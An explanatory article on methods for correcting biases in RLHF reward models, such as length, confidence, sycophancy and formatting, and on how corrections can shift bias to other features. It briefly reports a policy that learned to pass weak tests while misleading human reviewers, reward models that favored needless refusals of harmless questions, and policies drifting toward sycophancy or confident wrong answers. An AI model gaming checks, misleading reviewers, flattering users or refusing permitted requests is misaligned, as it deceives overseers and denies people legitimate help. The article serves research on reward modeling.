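A designer who finds a bias in a reward model can correct it in the training data, in the scores the model outputs or inside the network, or can use a different reward instead.

| Where the correction acts | What it needs | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and data | Rewritten pairs, or better labels | Retraining the reward model | The preference reverses, or disappears where people want it |
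| Scores | Scored answers and a way to measure the feature | Very little | The bias vanishes on average but remains, or reverses, within prompts |
| Inside the network | Access to the weights and examples of the feature | Little computing, some tuning | Useful behavior declines along with the bias |
| A new signal | A rubric or an answer key | Grading every answer | Behavior that the rubric or key leaves out gets worse |

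The choice of correction should depend on the cause. If raters chose by style because they missed errors, removing a style feature from the score would remove that cue but wouldn't add the missing information about errors.

### Adding pairs that oppose the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to try to correct the biases they had measured. They added training pairs in which the rejected answer was always the one with an exaggerated feature, such as jargon, and then fine-tuned the reward models on the enlarged dataset. The two answers in such a pair differ in little else, so the model can reduce its training loss only by valuing the feature less.

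The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

The gap halved, but disagreement over individual pairs fell by only about a sixth. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise in the human votes. But if the labels always favor the answer with less jargon, a model can learn only that jargon is worse on average, not that a specialist may want it. A designer could add pairs in which the answer with more jargon is better, such as a technical answer to a technical question.

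Adding too many pairs is also easy. In the formatting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, pairs that consistently favored lists made up only 0.7% of the data but created a strong preference for lists. A similar share of pairs against lists might create a strong aversion. The newer Skywork models that mark down padded but correct answers were probably overcorrected. It makes sense to add pairs in small batches and stop when the model prefers a feature as often as people do. The reward models already agreed with people about lists, so there was no reason to add pairs for that feature.

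### Subtracting what length predicts

A cheaper option is to leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang, Qiu and colleagues fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the answer's length, then subtract the prediction:

corrected score = r(x, y) − b(length of y),

where b is the fitted curve. Suppose answers of 100 words average 1.0 and answers of 300 words average 2.0. A 300-word answer that scored 2.2 keeps 0.2 points, while a 100-word answer that scored 1.5 keeps 0.5, so the shorter answer now wins. The method assumes that longer answers aren't better on average. If they are, the subtraction also removes credit they deserve.

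Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this correction on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval (general instructions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction appeared to work.

But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were much worse. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five favored longer answers after the correction, and the same four did so more strongly than before. One reward model's best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

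A likely reason is that the curve mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and scores for different prompts have no common zero point. If the essays happen to score higher, the curve shows that difference as an effect of length, and the correction then penalizes long answers to every prompt. A designer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. Lamparth and colleagues recommend such a centered correction because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the correction.

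### Rewarding confidence only when the answer is right

Subtraction suits a feature that should never count. Stated confidence is different, because a right answer should sound sure and a doubtful one should not. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng, Huang and colleagues attach a high or low confidence rating to each answer and train the reward model with the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

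The first term raises the score of a chosen answer that comes with high confidence, and the second raises the score of a rejected answer that comes with low confidence. Another version of the method leaves the reward model unchanged. During policy training, it rewards confidence when an answer scores above a running average and penalizes confidence when the answer scores below it. The researchers report that confidence matched accuracy more closely with both versions, and that performance was similar to ordinary training.

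Both versions use a preference or a score as a stand-in for correctness. If raters chose a fluent wrong answer, the loss trains the reward model to favor that answer, most strongly when it sounds certain. Where an answer key exists, a designer can replace the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with "right" and "wrong".

### Removing a direction inside the network

Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The last layer, the reward head, usually computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h + b. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in h that corresponds to a feature and remove it before h reaches the head.

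To find the direction, they collect h for two sets of texts that differ in the feature. For length, these are verbose and concise versions of the same correct math answers. For hedging, they are the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / (length of that difference).

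The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

When α is 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p. If the reward head takes a weighted sum, the score changes by −α (p · h)(w · p). With α at 1, p · h at 2 and w · p at 0.3, the score drops by 0.6. To remove several features at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular so that the correction doesn't subtract any shared part twice. The reward model doesn't need to be retrained.

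Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between padded and ordinary correct answers, both in the older model that rewarded padding and in the newer ones that penalized it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the hedging direction left accuracy at 70.1%. The statistical test rules out only a loss of five points or more. That is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a smaller but meaningful loss is still possible.

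The length correction also worked better than the fitted curve for selecting answers. With 64 answers per GSM8K question, average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the within-prompt correlation between length and score nearly disappeared. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. For that test, the researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers, because one built from math answers may not suit open-ended prompts.

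The strength α needs tuning for each model. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favored and its own accuracy after the researchers removed the directions linked to stated confidence. Higher correlations are better.

| Reward model | Unchanged | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
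| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two, presumably because the removed directions contained useful information about those two models' own certainty. Subtracting 1.5 times the component along each direction reverses its sign, and this reduced the correlation almost to zero in all three models.

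Fein and colleagues couldn't use this method to reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. This makes sense because a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, and removing everything that responds to the suggestion also removes that evidence.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

The methods so far require a designer to name the bias first. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, prepares corrections for a list of features, such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and then chooses among them for each new dataset. It works in three steps:

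1. Train a sparse autoencoder on differences between chosen and rejected answers, and assign one of its features to each named property. Natural differences, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites show the network what each feature should represent.
2. For each property, find the direction C in which h varies with it, and reduce the reward head's weight along that direction. The size of the edit is the one that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a set limit.
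3. On the new dataset, rank the properties by how strongly the score varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. Add the two ranks and apply the edits that come out on top.

The edit has the form

w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C,

where λ sets its size. This is closely related to the previous method, since removing a direction from h and removing it from w have the same effect on a weighted sum. The third step uses answers and scores but no preference labels. A sample of 100 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

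The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, with an earlier debiasing method that requires further training as a comparison.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

In the first two tests, style always points away from the right choice, so these gains don't rule out overcorrection.

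Training a policy gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version. Its answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the policy trained with the edited version higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and lower for sycophancy. When the policy was a small Llama model, the edited version again reduced sycophancy relative to the original, but quality was the same. The judge rated overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate or whether the policy still agreed with users who were right.

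BiasReducer chooses features that strongly influence the score, but that influence may be appropriate. A designer should therefore check the chosen edits against the list of which properties are wanted for which prompts.

### Rubrics with weights that a designer can read

A designer can also replace the single learned score with a sum of separate ones. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a public document about how they should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Each item describes one behavior, such as overstating certainty. For their experiments they used 89 items that varied enough among the answers or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is

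r(x, y) = Σ w_i · s_i(x, y),

where s_i is the score on item i and w_i is its weight. To set the first weights, the researchers had a model rank answers with the constitution as its guide, then fitted the weights that best predicted the rankings. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward favored sycophantic responses. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The mistake with Gemma was confined to the sign of one weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been spread across billions of parameters.

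Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They measured sycophancy by asking a model to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it or dislike it. A larger penalty made the two ratings more similar for all three models. The effect carried over to written arguments, though training had used only poems and math solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the grading was noisy. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviors can't have positive weights and desirable ones can't have negative weights. This prevents reversed weights, so nobody has to look for them.

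A rubric can also keep a policy from learning a bias in the preference labels if the rubric's items can't represent that bias. The researchers flipped some preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but policies trained with rubric rewards hardly changed. The rubric could penalize treating men and women differently, but it had no item that depended on which group benefited.

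The rubric takes work to write, and every answer has to be graded on dozens of items. The same model also graded the items, ranked the answers and served as the policy, so errors it consistently misses could affect every stage. These experiments optimized the reward only mildly, by picking the best answer from a fixed pool and training the policy to imitate it. They don't show what a policy would learn to do if it were trained to get high scores over many rounds of reinforcement learning.

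### What checkable answers leave out

When a program checks the final answer, natural-sounding prose can't make a wrong answer pass, but the check has to be complete. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on only two easy tests, the policy learned to write programs that passed them and misled human reviewers.

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't cover the explanation, the tone or the stated confidence. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". One remedy is to have the policy state a probability p and to reward it with

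1 − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given answer, the average reward is highest when p equals the true chance of being right, so neither bluffing nor needless hedging pays.

A developer who uses checks for math and a reward model for everything else still has to correct the reward model, because it scores advice, explanations and conversation, where natural-sounding errors are hardest to catch.

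### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

All of these corrections can fail through what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one feature, the policy shifts to another that the reward model also overrates. A test of the corrected feature won't detect this shift.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of answer equally often, and β is 0.1. In the first correction below, the right answers are short, so only the long answers lose points. In the second, the right answers include an explanation, so they lose some points too.

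| Kind of answer | Original score | Share after training | Score, first correction | Share | Score, second correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 12% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Wrong and long | 1.3 | 71% | 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 0.5 | Under 0.1% |
| Wrong, short and confident | 1.2 | 26% | 1.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 99% |

Both corrections eliminate the long wrong answers, so a designer who plotted only length would count both as successes. The first makes answers more accurate but more than triples the share of confident wrong answers. The second also makes answers less accurate.

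Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policies trained before and after:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the answers, the reward model and the correction stay the same, and only the policy that training starts from changes. Four starting policies lead to the four outcomes, but the score on the fixed answers is the same each time.

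This is a constructed example in a simple statistical setting, so it doesn't show how often benchmarks mislead in practice. The researchers also prove that measuring the trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and it requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of the features that matter.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a leading Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times at each value of λ.

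| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the length penalty didn't affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and that reward models already favor confident wording.

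However, the experiment doesn't show that the small increase in confidence led to the large loss of accuracy. A strong penalty might also have removed reasoning that the policy needed to recall the answer, in which case much of the damage is overcorrection. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, and a milder or better-fitted penalty might do less harm.

A reward that favors short answers could also cause substitution, by favoring flattering answers. In a separate measurement, the researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

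When Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight on political argument in their rubric experiments, the harmfulness of the policy's answers stayed fairly stable. This is some evidence that substitution isn't inevitable, at least under mild optimization and for features that the reward scores separately.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. One of these was the direction-removal method, which three of the same researchers had helped develop, although it improved quality for four of five reward models. For twelve others, researchers reported better policies but didn't report the effects on a stated list of other features. Those twelve corrections may have worked, but the published results don't show whether they moved the bias to other features.

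### A warning from RM-Bench

*Patterning in Practice* shows how a good result on one metric can be misleading. Its method, patterning, reweights the preference pairs and retrains the reward model. To choose the weights, the researchers sample slightly altered copies of the trained network and measure how the loss on each training pair covaries with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. These covariances, called susceptibilities, estimate how the benchmark losses would change if a pair were given more weight.

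The researchers then specify the change they want, which here is a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower loss on the normal and hard ones. The weight on pair j is

ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺ d)_j,

where d is the desired change, χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired change, to a first approximation. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

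For comparison, they built a crude rule of similar strength that set the weights from the difference in length alone. The table shows the accuracy from one run of each.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length rule | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With the length rule, the model does far better when the right answer is the plain one than when it is the elaborate one, so the rule has replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias against them. Anyone who looked only at the hard comparisons would miss this and choose the length rule. The researchers didn't tune the rule, and a gentler version might have worked better.

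Patterning gives a more balanced result. Some loss on the easy comparisons is appropriate because part of the original model's 87.6% came from style. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in the first three columns. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, didn't improve, so the corrected model relies less on style but is no better at recognizing the right answer. Over five runs, accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell by an average of 14.0 on the easy ones.

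The averages also hide a serious failure on the part of RM-Bench with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A reward model should score a full answer to these questions above a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the easy comparisons and from 92% to 75% on the normal ones, where losing a style cue can't explain the drop.

The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. This was meant to reduce a preference for length, but it taught the reward model to favor needless refusals. Restoring those weights to 1 reduced the loss on the easy comparisons from 44 points to 13 and kept the overall gain on the hard ones.

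A target with separate goals for each subject nearly eliminated this problem but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The resulting weights also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family, but much less well for a Llama model.

### An acceptance test

A designer can check a correction by repeating the earlier tests on both the original and corrected reward models, including the tests for features that nobody tried to fix.

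1. Before making the correction, list the features to watch and how much change in each is acceptable. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Add needless refusals, layout and human-like tone for a general assistant.
2. Run controlled pairs for every feature on the list. The corrected model's choices should move toward people's choices without passing them, and a wrong answer with the feature shouldn't beat a right answer without it. For sycophancy, include users who are right.
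3. Report RM-Bench separately for each subject and for the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Reject the correction if accuracy on the normal comparisons falls noticeably or accuracy on the hard ones overtakes the easy ones. Check RewardBench 2 for wider damage.
4. Compare the spread of scores within prompts. If a correction halves every difference in score, training with β at 0.05 has the same effect as training the original reward with β at 0.1. The policy will then look less biased just because it has moved less, so rescale the scores before comparing policies.
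5. Run best-of-N and a short training run with both rewards, starting from at least two policies of different families. Measure correctness with an independent check, along with every feature on the list.
6. Search the new policy's high-scoring answers for patterns that aren't on the list, and add any that turn up.

The correction is acceptable if correctness improves and no other unwanted feature changes by more than the variation between repeated runs. If correctness improves but another feature gets worse, the designer has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. For example, a reward that produces slightly wordy answers may be better than one that produces short answers that are confidently wrong.
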